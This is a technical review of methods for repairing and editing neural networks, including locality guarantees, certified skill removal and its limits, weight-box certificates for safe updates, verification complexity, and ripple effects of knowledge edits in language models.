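A hard switch would remove the strip. The network already computes which neurons are on, so a program could add p only when the pattern matches that of A. The output would then jump at the border. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes PatchPro, which uses hard switches for small boxes around images that an attacker can alter to fool the network. PatchPro trains each patch until a verification tool proves that the classification is right throughout the box. If the patches applied only inside the boxes, every other input would get the original output,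 and PatchPro would have proofs of both claims. But it also uses a heuristic to assign patches to inputs outside the boxes, to make those inputs harder to attack, so the repair is not exactly local.

REASSURE's proof that the repair works also requires that a single linear correction can fix all the faulty inputs in a region. Tao and colleagues point out that two faulty inputs in the same region may require outputs that no such correction can give. In that case the software returns an incorrect network without reporting a conflict. If two neighbouring regions have different specifications, the output on their common border may violate both.

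### How the repairs performed

The main comparisons date from 2021 and 2023 and mostly concern networks that are tiny by current standards. Fu and Li trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, then repaired it on some of the test images it had misclassified. Before the repair, its accuracy on the full test set was 98.0%.

| Images repaired | REASSURE | PRDNN | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
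|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 78.6% | 98.4% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 96.7% | 67.0% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 81.9% | 99.0% |

After 100 repairs, REASSURE did as well as retraining, without needing the original training data. Test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, but the repaired images came from the 10,000-image test set, and correcting 100 of them raises accuracy by one point. The increase is therefore no evidence that the repair helped with any other image.

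The second test used a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs. The network should advise a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, but 87 linear regions broke this rule. Fu and Li repaired 10 to 87 of these regions and then checked 79 others where the network had correctly advised a strong left turn for an aircraft approaching from the right. REASSURE introduced errors in none of the 79 regions, while PRDNN introduced errors in up to 8% of them when it edited the first layer and up to 66% when it edited the last.

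Tao and colleagues later repaired a small classifier on 100 foggy digits, then tested it on 9,000 other foggy digits and on ordinary ones. APRNN raised accuracy on the other foggy digits by 31.5 points and lowered it on ordinary digits by 1.3. For PRDNN, the figures were 23.3 and 2.1. REASSURE had no effect on either set, and nor did a lookup table of the 100 corrected answers. The table took less than a second to build, compared with about eight minutes for REASSURE.

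### From small networks to transformers

On images, a REASSURE repair to one linear region is very local and almost useless for similar inputs, because linear regions in high dimensions are tiny. A network with 200 hidden neurons has up to 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) activation patterns, although many never occur, and two photographs of the same object will almost never switch on exactly the same neurons. Even on flat triangles between rotated versions of five digits, Tao and colleagues sampled 3,187 separate regions. Repairing a larger area therefore means finding and patching a huge number of regions.

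Each patch also has to store the inequalities that describe its region. In the collision-avoidance network, most of these were redundant, so Fu and Li kept about three per region, and an average patch added only 66 parameters. Patches add far more parameters to a network with 784 inputs. Patches for 500 regions enlarged one digit classifier from 150,210 parameters to 318 million, and classifying one image then took a minute and 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

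For larger networks, Fu and Li start the patch at a hidden layer, where vectors are usually shorter and fewer neurons remain. They did this for a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. A patch added 500,000 parameters on average, 0.1% of what it would have added at the input. After 50 repairs, accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 83.1% before the repairs and 68.9% with PRDNN.

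But this repair is local only in feature space, the space of vectors at that hidden layer. The theorem's guarantee now applies to feature vectors outside the repaired region and its surrounding strip. The earlier layers determine which images produce which vectors, so two images that look unrelated may have feature vectors in the same region and receive the same correction. Fu and Li acknowledge that the method loses its locality guarantee in input space, and suggest that the repair may generalize better in return.

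Transformers also lack the linear regions that the proof needs. Attention uses the softmax function, which exponentiates its inputs and divides each result by the sum of the results, and it multiplies the resulting weights by vectors that depend on the same text. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size. None of these steps is linear over a region, so the largest output over a polytope may lie in its interior, where checking the corners would miss it.

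Many language models use smooth activation functions, such as GELU, instead of ReLU. APRNN can still repair a list of inputs in a network with GELU, but after 100 repairs to a small digit classifier, accuracy on ordinary digits had fallen by 42 points.

Moving REASSURE's patch to the end of a language model doesn't make its effect local. After the last normalisation, a standard model has only one linear layer before it turns the scores into probabilities. That layer has a single linear region containing the final vectors of all possible texts, so a patch for this region would change the scores for every text, just as an ordinary edit to the last layer does.

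PREPARED can work with BERT because it needs only bounds on a layer's possible outputs and can freeze the early layers while editing the last few. It could in principle prove that protected inputs keep their labels, if someone can describe those inputs as a polytope and state what the output should be. That is difficult for a chatbot. Tao and Thakur say that chatbot safety may be hard or impossible to specify formally.

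## Can the effect of an edit be certified?

Repair methods look for new weights that meet a specification. Many edits come from other sources, such as interpretability experiments or fine-tuning, and their effects still need to be proved. A verifier can check the finished edit, or it can compute in advance a region of acceptable weights within which every later edit must stay. Researchers have done both for small networks. For full-sized language models, they have so far covered only short lists of recorded prompts or a small classifier on top of a frozen model.

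### Claims about a finished edit

Uddin and colleagues study networks with one output per skill, which is positive when the network uses the skill. In their smallest example, the network receives two numbers between 0 and 1. Skill A should fire when the first number is above 0.5, and skill B when the second one is. Suppose an edit is meant to remove A and leave B alone. The claims to prove are

removal: f′_A(x) ≤ 0 for every x in a region where A used to fire

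preservation: f′_B(x) > 0 for every x in a region where B should fire, and f′_B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in a region where it should not.

A solver can prove a claim by searching for a counterexample. It receives the weights as exact fractions and splits each ReLU neuron into two cases, on and off. If no combination of cases allows an input in the region to violate the claim, the claim holds for all the infinitely many inputs there. Otherwise, the solver returns an input that violates it.

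The certified radius is the largest ε for which the claim still holds after the region grows by ε on every side. A claim that holds on a region also holds on every part of it, so a verifier can find the radius by binary search. On a scale from 0 to 1, finding it to within 0.001 takes at most 12 calls to the solver. In one edited model, B provably fires whenever the second input is between 0.6 and 1, with a radius of 0.0961, so the proof reaches down to 0.5039. A radius above 0.1 would have meant that B fires below 0.5, where it shouldn't, so a small radius doesn't always mean the edit is fragile.

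A counts as removed if its output never rises above zero, even if that output still varies. Uddin and colleagues therefore add a stricter check. They give the solver two copies of the edited network whose inputs differ only in the number that A depends on, and ask how far apart A's outputs can be. In a model with separate neurons for the two skills, switching off A's neurons reduced this difference from 22 to less than 0.001. In a model whose skills shared neurons, a similar edit provably removed A but reduced the difference only from 63 to 10, so the information behind the skill was still reaching the output.

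### Why tests cannot prove removal

A solver needs access to the weights. Uddin and colleagues prove that a tester who can only run the model cannot rule out that the skill remains. For any finite list of test inputs, they construct an edited network that passes every test and still has the skill on a whole range of other inputs.

1. The test inputs have finitely many first coordinates, so some interval from c − w to c + w contains none of them.
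2. Three ReLU neurons can form a tent inside that interval:

   tent(x₀) = β · [ ReLU(x₀ − c + w) − 2·ReLU(x₀ − c) + ReLU(x₀ − c − w) ].

The tent is zero up to c − w, rises with slope β to a height of βw at c, and falls back to zero at c + w. It stays at zero after that because the slopes β, −2β and β cancel. Let A's output be the sum of a main group of neurons and the tent, minus βw/2. Before the edit, the main group is strong enough to produce the right decision everywhere. The edit switches off the main group, which leaves f′_A = tent − βw/2. The tent is zero at every test input, so the output there is negative and A seems to be gone. But the tent is higher than βw/2 at every point within w/2 of c, so A still fires there.

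Whoever builds the example can make the region where skill A survives as narrow as they like. Skill B runs on other neurons, so claims that the edit preserves it are true, and even a solver would confirm them.

Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help if the choice follows a fixed rule. Suppose the tester approves a network from which A really is gone. The tester has tried only finitely many inputs, so a tent fits between them. Adding the tent leaves the outputs on those inputs unchanged, so the tester runs the same tests and approves the network again. If the tent is tall enough, however, A now fires near the tent's peak.

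The theorem does not cover testers who choose inputs at random or anyone who analyses the weights, as the solver does. Random tests can show that a surviving skill is probably rare. A limit on the output's slope would also be enough to make finite testing work, because no tent could then fit between the points of a closely spaced grid on which every output is clearly negative.

In the constructed example that passed 40,401 grid tests, the surviving band was 0.0006 wide and lay between grid points 0.002 apart. The grid's 201 columns span a width of 0.4, so the band takes up 0.15% of the region. A set of 300 random tests also missed the band, which had a 64% chance of happening. About 2,000 random tests would have had a 95% chance of finding it, so random testing would have been far more efficient than the grid here.

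Ordinary training can produce the same problem. Uddin and colleagues searched 160 trained models with four or five inputs. In three of them, an edit passed a full grid, 1,000 random tests and the preservation checks, but the solver still found an input where the skill survived. None of two million more random inputs landed in the regions where the skill survived, so with 95% confidence those regions make up less than 0.00015% of the input space. The same search found no such cases among 160 models with two or three inputs. A fault this rare matters mainly if someone is looking for it, and an attacker with access to the weights could also use a solver to search for it.

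### Ablation and steering

The guarantee also depends on the type of edit. Ablation sets the output of chosen neurons to zero. Steering adds a fixed vector to the neurons' inputs, and its strength is called the dose. For a network with one hidden layer, Uddin and colleagues compare ablation with a form of steering that lowers the input of the same neurons by a dose s:

steered output = ablated output + Σ wⱼ · ReLU(zⱼ − s).

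The sum runs over the chosen neurons, zⱼ is a neuron's input before the edit, and wⱼ is its weight in the skill's output. Once s is at least as large as every possible zⱼ, the sum is zero and the two edits are identical.

At lower doses, the leftover sum can bring a skill back as the dose increases. Suppose three neurons always receive the inputs 1, 2 and 3, their weights are 4, −4 and 2, and the ablated output is −1. The unedited output is 1, so the skill is present. A dose of 1 gives −1 − 4 + 4 = −1 and removes the skill. A dose of 2 gives −1 + 2 = 1 and restores it, because the neuron with the negative weight is silent and the last one is active. A dose of 3 removes it again. This can't happen if none of the weights are negative, but in general a proof for one dose doesn't carry over to a stronger one.

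A common steering vector is the difference between the average internal vectors for two groups of inputs. In practice, steering usually pushes many neurons at once, including some that serve other skills. B's output at a given input then changes in proportion to the dose, until some neuron switches on or off. In the toy model with separate neurons, ablation left B's certified radius at 0.0996. Steering reduced it to 0.0908 at a dose of 4 and to 0.0656 at a dose of 16, and higher doses broke B. In a small transformer, no dose both removed A and preserved B.

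Uddin and colleagues conclude that "surgical" edits such as ablation remove a skill with provably no collateral damage. Their theorem supports this only if the removed neurons have no influence on B. Ablation lowered B's radius from 0.094 to 0.074 in a deeper network and from 0.034 to 0.013 in the small transformer. B still worked throughout its original region in both cases, but with a smaller margin.

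### Where the proofs run out

The table gives the certified radii after ablation or a similar edit. "Varying inputs" is the number of coordinates that may change within the region. For two models, the search for the removal radius stopped at a preset limit.

| Model | Varying inputs | Method | Removal radius | Preservation radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, 16 hidden neurons | 2 | Exact | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 |
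| Deeper network, 12 and 8 hidden neurons | 3 | Exact | at least 0.5 | 0.0742 |
| Transformer with threshold gates, width 8 | 48 | Exact | 0.0156 | 0.0125 |
| Softmax transformer, width 64, two layers | 448 | Bound propagation | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

The transformer with threshold gates is piecewise linear, so the solver can treat it exactly. The proof covers every possible sequence of six tokens, plus noise in the embeddings. To avoid a separate case for each sequence, Uddin and colleagues let every position hold any mixture of token embeddings. These mixtures include the real tokens, so a proof for all mixtures also holds for the real tokens.

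Exact solving doesn't scale much further. The solver needed 230 seconds to prove a single claim about an unedited model with width 8, one attention head, six tokens and a little noise. It failed to finish within the 300-second limit at width 12, and it failed even without noise at width 16 with two heads and eight tokens. The internal vectors of Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries, and the number of cases can double with each added neuron.

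Standard transformers also contain softmax and normalisation, which the solver can't express. For these, Uddin and colleagues use bound propagation, which encloses each nonlinear step between two straight lines. Like the bounds in PREPARED, the resulting bounds never prove a false claim but can be too loose to prove a true one. On the toy network, the method gave the same radii as the exact solver.

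The edit to the softmax transformer blocks attention at particular positions, because a search found no separate set of heads and neurons for skill A. It reduces accuracy on A to chance and leaves B at 100%. Removal is certified up to a radius of 0.0091, and the best attack first succeeded at 0.03, so the true radius lies between the two. For the two preservation claims, attacks first succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1, which leaves a gap of up to a factor of ten.

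These radii apply to noise added to a prompt's embedding, which no user can produce by typing. Replacing a single token moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius for removal, so the certified ball around one prompt contains no other prompt. The smaller transformer's certificate is more useful in this respect because it covers every sequence the model can receive. The skills in all these experiments also follow exact rules, such as whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks, and harmful abilities rarely follow such rules.

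### Certificates for recorded prompts

Andric makes certificates workable for real language models by limiting them to tested inputs. BlockCert's editing experiment uses TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, a small chat model with 22 blocks. The edit scales the output of the feed-forward step in block 15 to 33% of its original size. Andric tested both models on 12 harmful and 12 harmless prompts, and identified refusals by searching for key phrases. The original model refused none of the harmful prompts and the edited model refused three, while both still answered the harmless ones. The same edit at 25% strength produced two refusals.

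According to the certificate, the edit moved the model's internal vectors on the recorded prompts by at most 4.26 at block 15 and 42.23 at the end. The disturbance thus grew about tenfold through the later blocks. Andric also proves a bound for all inputs by multiplying Lipschitz bounds as before, and checks the proof by computer. The bounds for the five blocks listed in the paper range from about 160,000 to 600,000. Six blocks come after the edited one, and if each had the smallest of these bounds, the theorem would bound the growth only by a factor of about 10³¹. As Andric acknowledges, bounds of this kind are far too loose to explain the measured values.

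Uddin and colleagues object that BlockCert measures how far the outputs moved rather than what the model now does. An edit can move the outputs a lot without removing a harmful skill, or move them slightly and still break a useful one. This objection is strong against using such a certificate as proof of removal, but weaker against using it for locality, which is about how little the outputs change. If the final vector for a recorded prompt moves less than the distance to the nearest point where the answer would change, the answer stays the same.

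### A box of acceptable weights

A verifier that checks finished edits has to start again after each one. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do the work once, before anyone makes an edit. They look for a locally invariant domain, which is a connected set T of weights that contains the current weights θ and satisfies

E[ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

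The function φ measures failure on something worth protecting, such as the error rate on an earlier task, and the average runs over that task's inputs x and correct answers y. Once T is known, anyone can train the model further with any data and algorithm. If the new weights fall outside T, moving them to the nearest point in T restores the guarantee.

The current weights alone form such a set, but it leaves no room for edits, so T should be as large as possible. Searching through sets of every shape is impractical, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use boxes, which give each weight its own interval. Moving weights back into a box is easy because each weight outside its interval is set to the nearest endpoint.

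Suppose a linear classifier receives the vector (1, 2). The correct class has weights (1, 1) and scores 3, and the other class has weights (0, 1) and scores 2. If every weight may move by up to α, the correct class scores at least 3 − 3α and the other scores at most 2 + 3α. The correct class is certain to score higher if α is below 1/6. In a network with several layers, the same calculation gives an interval for every neuron, then for every score. It takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

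An optimiser then widens the intervals, and a penalty applies whenever the guaranteed accuracy falls below the required level. A final calculation checks the box that the final intervals form. If there are several earlier tasks, the weights must stay where all their boxes overlap.

The average over all possible inputs has to be estimated from a sample. For an accuracy measured on N independent examples, the true value is, with probability 1 − β, at most

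√( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

below the measured one. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this correction is 3.9 percentage points, so a box that guarantees 90% accuracy on the sample guarantees 86.1% in general. The argument requires examples that had no part in choosing the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out data, but their pseudocode trains the model and computes the box on the same sample.

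The method was tested on a small image classifier that learned the ten handwritten digits in five pairs. Its accuracy was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. In tests on a larger image classifier and on text, the main network stayed frozen and the box applied only to a small classifier on top. In one group of these tests, the small classifier was a linear layer that detected hate speech from the internal vectors of commercial and open embedding models. After learning to classify one collection of comments, it adapted to five others while keeping a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the first.

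The method is restricted to the top of the network because interval bounds become looser with every layer. They loosen because the calculation lets each weight take its worst value separately for each neuron and each input. In a deep network, the intervals for the early layers may be so narrow that their weights can barely change. The same problem would arise for an edit in the middle of a language model.

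A large box can also be large in directions that don't help with the next task. In one digit experiment, a box computed without information about the next task allowed an accuracy of only 20% on that task. Using a small sample from the next task to decide which weights to hold fixed raised accuracy to 73%. Without such a sample, the best result from fixing some of the weights was 39%. The extra computation was moderate, with two digit tasks taking 43 seconds in total, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

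This guarantee covers average accuracy over a distribution, not whether individual answers stay the same. An edited hate-speech classifier can keep its guaranteed accuracy while misclassifying different comments than before. But the guarantee holds for every edit inside the box, including hostile ones, whereas checking a finished edit covers only that edit.

### Policies that stay safe

An average allows some failures, but *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) obtains a guarantee for every case by choosing worlds with few enough situations to list. It trains policies, networks that choose an action in each situation. In the game Frozen Lake, for example, the policy must cross a grid without stepping into a hole. Someone first specifies which moves are unsafe in each square. A square with at least one unsafe move is safety-critical, and the policy must prefer a safe move in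 every such square.

SafeAdapt's "Rashomon set" is again a box of weights in which every policy meets this requirement. Computing it requires a smooth quantity to optimise, and Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability of the safe moves. If a square has M safe moves and their total probability is above M/(1 + M), the most probable move must be safe. With two safe moves, for example, the threshold is 2/3. If the total exceeds it, at least one safe move has a probability above 1/3, while all the unsafe moves together have less than 1/3.

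The condition is stricter than necessary. A policy that gives 25% to the only safe move and 18.75% to each of four unsafe ones ranks the safe move first, but fails the test because 25% is below 1/2. The method also applies the threshold for the largest M to every square. Both make the box smaller than it needs to be.

Once the box is ready, the policy learns a new layout of the lake, and after each training step any weights outside their intervals are moved back inside. The table shows averages over ten runs on a four-by-four grid. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method, penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task.

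| Method | Critical squares with a safe choice, old layout | Safe episodes, old layout | Success, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ordinary training, the policy still chose safely in 88% of the critical squares but fell into a hole in nine out of ten episodes. A few changed decisions are enough to cause a fall if they lie on the path the policy takes. On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt remained safe on the old layout, but its success on the new one fell to 88%, compared with 100% for the other methods.

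The guarantee covers only the behavior included in the specification. In a second game, the policy collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. After learning a new arrangement with SafeAdapt, the policy still avoided every poisoned apple in the old one, but its average reward there had dropped from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary training. That drop is a large side effect under the definition of locality used for edits. The theorem also requires a finite list of situations and a policy that always takes its most probable action. A chatbot meets neither condition if it accepts texts of any length and samples its words at random.

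### The cost of exact proofs

The problem is computationally hard, although better software can help exact solvers handle more cases. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in an earlier proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input leads to a given kind of output. It also shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only one negative value, zero and one positive value. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar result for showing that a one-layer network's output never exceeds a limit. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can answer such questions quickly for every network.

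Rounding can make the problem harder still. Many deployed models store their weights in a few bits to save memory. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), verifying such networks against specifications written in terms of individual bits is PSPACE-hard, which is generally believed to be harder than NP-complete. Uddin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by proving their claims for exact arithmetic and, for several models, adding a margin much larger than the rounding error.

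Some lower bounds on verification time are now unproven because they relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that any algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. For example, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used it to show that the exponent in the running time has to grow with the square of the number of layers plus the number of inputs. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster algorithm, with a computer-checked proof. The lower bounds for verification may still be true. The NP-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis, so they still hold.

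None of this makes a verifier faster today. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm begins to differ from trying every possible assignment only at 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

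## Can an edit be both local and general?

A certificate assumes the edit scope is already defined. If the scope is a single prompt, locality is fairly easy to achieve, as GRACE shows, but such an edit hardly ever changes the answer to a reworded question. Locality is harder to achieve when the edit must also cover rewordings and consequences, because a rewording may lie further from the edited prompt inside the model than a protected prompt does, and because for many edits nobody can say exactly which other answers should change.

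### How quickly an edit can fade

Let g(x) = f′(x) − f(x) be the change that an edit makes to the output, and suppose g has Lipschitz bound L. If the change has size m at the edited input, then at any input x at distance s from it,

‖g(x)‖ ≥ m − Ls.

This is because g can vary by at most Ls between the two inputs, so its size can fall by at most Ls. With m = 12 and L = 2, the output at distance 4 must change by at least 4. A protected prompt at that distance can keep its exact output only if L is at least 12/4 = 3.

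Small Lipschitz bounds limit how much a disturbance can grow in the later layers, but they also widen the region that an edit must affect. If f and f′ both have bound B, then g has a bound of at most 2B, so the output must change at every input closer than m/(2B) to the edited one.

Suppose a paraphrase lies at distance 6 from the edited prompt and a protected prompt lies at distance 4. Any ball centered on the edited prompt that contains the paraphrase also contains the protected prompt. A gate that applies the edit within a fixed distance of the edited prompt must therefore either miss the paraphrase or apply the edit to the protected prompt, even if the gate switches abruptly and has no finite Lipschitz bound.

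Other shapes can separate the two prompts. If they lie in opposite directions from the edited prompt, they are 10 apart, and a flat boundary between them would work. If they lie in the same direction, they are 2 apart, and the whole change has to disappear over that distance, so L must be at least m/2. Someone who knows the paraphrase in advance can also put a second ball around it. Separation is impossible only when both prompts have the same vector at the point where the edit acts, as questions about the UK's capital and its prime minister do at the token "UK". How much this obstacle matters depends on where real models place paraphrases.

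### Where rewordings lie

Yan, Wang and colleagues measured this in Llama 2 in *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024), using the fraction from the interference formula, which is the share of a ROME edit that another key receives. For each of 100 CounterFact facts, they used a language model to generate ten other names for the subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". With these names, the share generally fell from 1 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. With 512 tokens of unrelated text before the subject, the share was between 0.2 and 0.9.

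They also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages with large overlaps. The closest match for "Michael Jordan" was a passage about career assists ending in "Kobe", and the closest for "BMW Z3" was one ending in "The Toyota Celica". These overlaps are raw values of k′ᵀC⁻¹k, not shares, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.4. They are also the most extreme cases in a very large sample. An unrelated key plausibly sometimes lies closer to the edit than a rewording does, but the measurements don't show how often.

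Yan and colleagues derive two thresholds. Every rewording needs an overlap above β_min, and every unrelated key should have one below β_max. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the length of the new value, so a longer value helps the edit reach distant rewordings but also makes it more likely to affect unrelated facts. The derivation assumes that the edited layer reaches the output through a single attention step. Staying below β_max is sufficient but not necessary to protect an unrelated fact, because a key above it may receive a change that doesn't affect its answer.

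Their remedy, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), adds a small trained network in front of the edited matrix. The network moves the keys for a subject's other names towards the edited key, and a gate turns this move on or off at each token. The table shows single CounterFact edits, tested on names that were not in REP's training data. EMMET, a method related to ROME, can make many edits at once.

| Editor and model | New names, without REP | New names, with REP | Locality, without REP | Locality, with REP |
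|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama 2 7B | 63% | 76% | 96% | 95% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 82% | 89% | 89% | 86% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2 7B | 75% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| EMMET, Qwen2 7B | 71% | 89% | 93% | 76% |

The paper's main text reports a locality loss of at most 1.6 points, but that figure comes from Llama 2. On Qwen2, using REP with EMMET raised generality by about as much as it lowered locality.

In one of their robustness tests, Yan and colleagues shuffle the tokens of the subject's name, and the edited model passes if it still gives the new answer. They acknowledge that a shuffled name doesn't keep its meaning, so another tester could reasonably treat the shuffled prompt as one the edit shouldn't affect and count the same answer as a side effect.

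### An impossibility theorem

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Dongxin Guo from May 2026, contains a "Locality-Generalisation Impossibility" theorem. It concerns n facts whose keys w₁, …, wₙ have length 1 in d dimensions, with α = n/d greater than 1. The keys overlap because of superposition, but the theorem assumes that they are nearly at right angles:

|wᵢ · wⱼ| ≤ c/√d for i ≠ j, and Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≤ c²α, summed over all j ≠ i.

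According to the theorem, any weight change that moves the value for wᵢ by exactly r also moves the other values by an average of at least

(c/√d) · (1 − 1/α) · ‖r‖.

Guo concludes that perfect locality and perfect generalisation are jointly impossible, and derives a budget for the number of edits:

K* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α)),

where τ is the tolerable total disturbance and η is the size of one edit. For Llama 2 7B, the budget is about 13. The proof has four main steps:

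1. Start with the smallest weight change that makes the edit, r·wᵢᵀ. It moves the value for wⱼ by r(wᵢ · wⱼ), and the proof takes the size of this movement to be at least c‖r‖/√d.
2. Add a correction that has no effect on wᵢ. Each row of the correction then has d − 1 free numbers.
3. Perfect locality imposes n − 1 equations on each row. If n is larger than d, there are more equations than free numbers, and the proof concludes that n − d facts keep their full disturbance.
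4. Add up the disturbance over K independent edits and find where it exceeds τ.

The proof doesn't support the conclusion. "Perfect generalisation" here means only that the matrix returns the new value for one key. The proof doesn't cover rewordings, so at most it could show that locality conflicts with making the edit at all.

The inequality itself can also fail. The assumption sets an upper limit on the overlaps, but step 1 uses it as a lower limit. Take d = 3 and c = 1.1, the value Guo uses for Llama 2. Let the edited key be (0, 0, 1) and the other keys (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87, 0). These keys satisfy both parts of the assumption, so the theorem implies an average movement of at least 0.16 times the length of r. But the weight change r·(0, 0, 1) doesn't move any of the other three values. The example also contradicts step 3, since a system with more equations than unknowns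 can still have a solution.

A weaker statement is true. From the least-squares formula for ROME, the smallest possible total squared movement of all n values, including the edited one, is ‖r‖²/hᵢ, where hᵢ = wᵢᵀC⁻¹wᵢ. If the keys span the space, the n numbers hᵢ add up to d, so their average is 1/α. For edits of equal size, averaged over all the facts one could edit, the mean squared movement of the other values is therefore at least

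(1 − 1/α) · ‖r‖² / d.

With Guo's figures for Llama 2 (α = 2.1 and d = 4,096), the square root of this bound is about 1.1% of the length of r. So if a matrix stores more facts than its keys have dimensions, edits to it can't all be perfectly local. But a disturbance of 1% may well leave every answer the same.

The budget has problems of its own. For independent edits, the typical disturbance grows with the square root of K, so it reaches τ at

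K = τ²d / (c²η²(1 − 1/α)),

which is about 85 with the same numbers. Step 4 also relies on Markov's inequality, which limits how likely a large disturbance is and so can't prove that one must occur.

Guo's measurements are better than the proof. In Llama 2 7B, the share of unrelated facts that survived ROME edits fell from 99% after one edit to 91% after 10 and 84% after 15. Across four models of different sizes, the observed budgets were 5, 6, 9 and 13, close to the predictions. However, Guo chose the tolerance τ to match the point of measurable damage, and varying it between 0.05 and 0.15 moves the prediction for Llama 2 from 6 to 19. The results cover only ROME, so they don't establish a limit for every editor.

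The thesis also lists exceptions. Perfect locality is possible if there are no more facts than dimensions, and the theorem may not hold if training has separated the model's features so that the assumption about overlaps fails. The budget is an average, so some sequences of edits can exceed it harmlessly while others fail before reaching it. Edits of higher rank, or spread over several layers, have larger budgets. The argument doesn't cover gated edits, because their effect is not one fixed matrix multiplied by the key.

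### Facts that have to change

Even with perfectly separated keys, an editor would have to determine which facts to change. Suppose an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son. The model's answer about Jack's siblings should then include Johnny's daughter, Lily-Rose. If that answer stayed the same, the edit would be more local but less correct.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test such consequences. It contains 4,000 edits, each with about 19 to 27 test questions drawn from the Wikidata knowledge base. Some cover logical consequences, such as who a new child's siblings are. Others use a different name for the subject or combine the new fact with a second one, as in "Where was Johnny Depp's son born?" The rest check that other facts about the subject survive, and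 that adding a child, for example, doesn't remove the existing ones.

The researchers wrote rules by hand for 54 relations to decide which facts should change. Changing someone's mother, for instance, may change their siblings, aunts and uncles. If the rules did not list a relation as dependent on the edited one, the researchers treated the subject's facts under that relation as protected.

RippleEdits scores only successful edits, and only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66%. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 27% of the questions about logical consequences and 38% of those about protected facts on the same subject, so the edits were neither general nor local. ROME did much better with other names for the subject, where all editors scored at least 87%. That is well above the 63% that Yan and colleagues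 measured for ROME, perhaps because RippleEdits uses only names under which the model already knew the original fact.

Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. The table compares this method with ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, for edits to facts about well-known subjects.

| Method | Logical consequences | Protected facts about the subject |
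|---|---|---|
| ROME | 22% | 21% |
| New fact in the prompt | 57% | 78% |

Both scores rose together, so greater generality doesn't always reduce locality. But comparing methods on this benchmark requires some care because, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out, each method's scores cover only the edits that worked. In that paper's tests, between 18 and 99 of 100 edits worked, depending on the setup.

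The links between facts inside a model also need not match the logical links between them. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations between internal vectors, which can differ from how people organise the same knowledge. For example, Qin and colleagues found that a sentence and its negation had similar gradients.

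### Sorting the neighbours

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each edit two lists, one of related facts that should change and one of facts that should stay. They first tested five existing editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, while 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit made more of the required changes than ROME but also corrupted more of the facts that should have stayed. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph, did best on both measures.

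Damage was more common where the protected facts' keys were densely packed. For the facts that should change, moderately close keys helped, but very close keys could make things worse if the facts needed different answers. A theorem in the paper explains why. If the edited matrix W′ maps keys kᵢ and kⱼ to values vᵢ and vⱼ, then

‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖ ≤ ‖W′‖ · ‖kᵢ − kⱼ‖,

and the theorem is a weighted sum of the squares of such inequalities. It is another version of the slope problem, in which nearby inputs with very different required outputs need a steep function.

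Their method, JNO, chooses the new values for all the facts on the first list together. It penalises large changes to keys that lie close to protected ones, and refuses an edit if the planned values don't produce the intended answers. They tested JNO and other editors on 839 sequential RippleEdits edits to Llama 3 8B, giving every editor the same lists. JNO scored 72% on both logical consequences and protected facts about the subject, compared with 63% and 59% for the best other editors. Without the option to refuse, it scored about 66% on each. On CounterFact, JNO still passed 77% of the locality tests after 2,000 edits, which is hard to reconcile with Guo's claim that locality degrades uncontrollably after about 13 edits.

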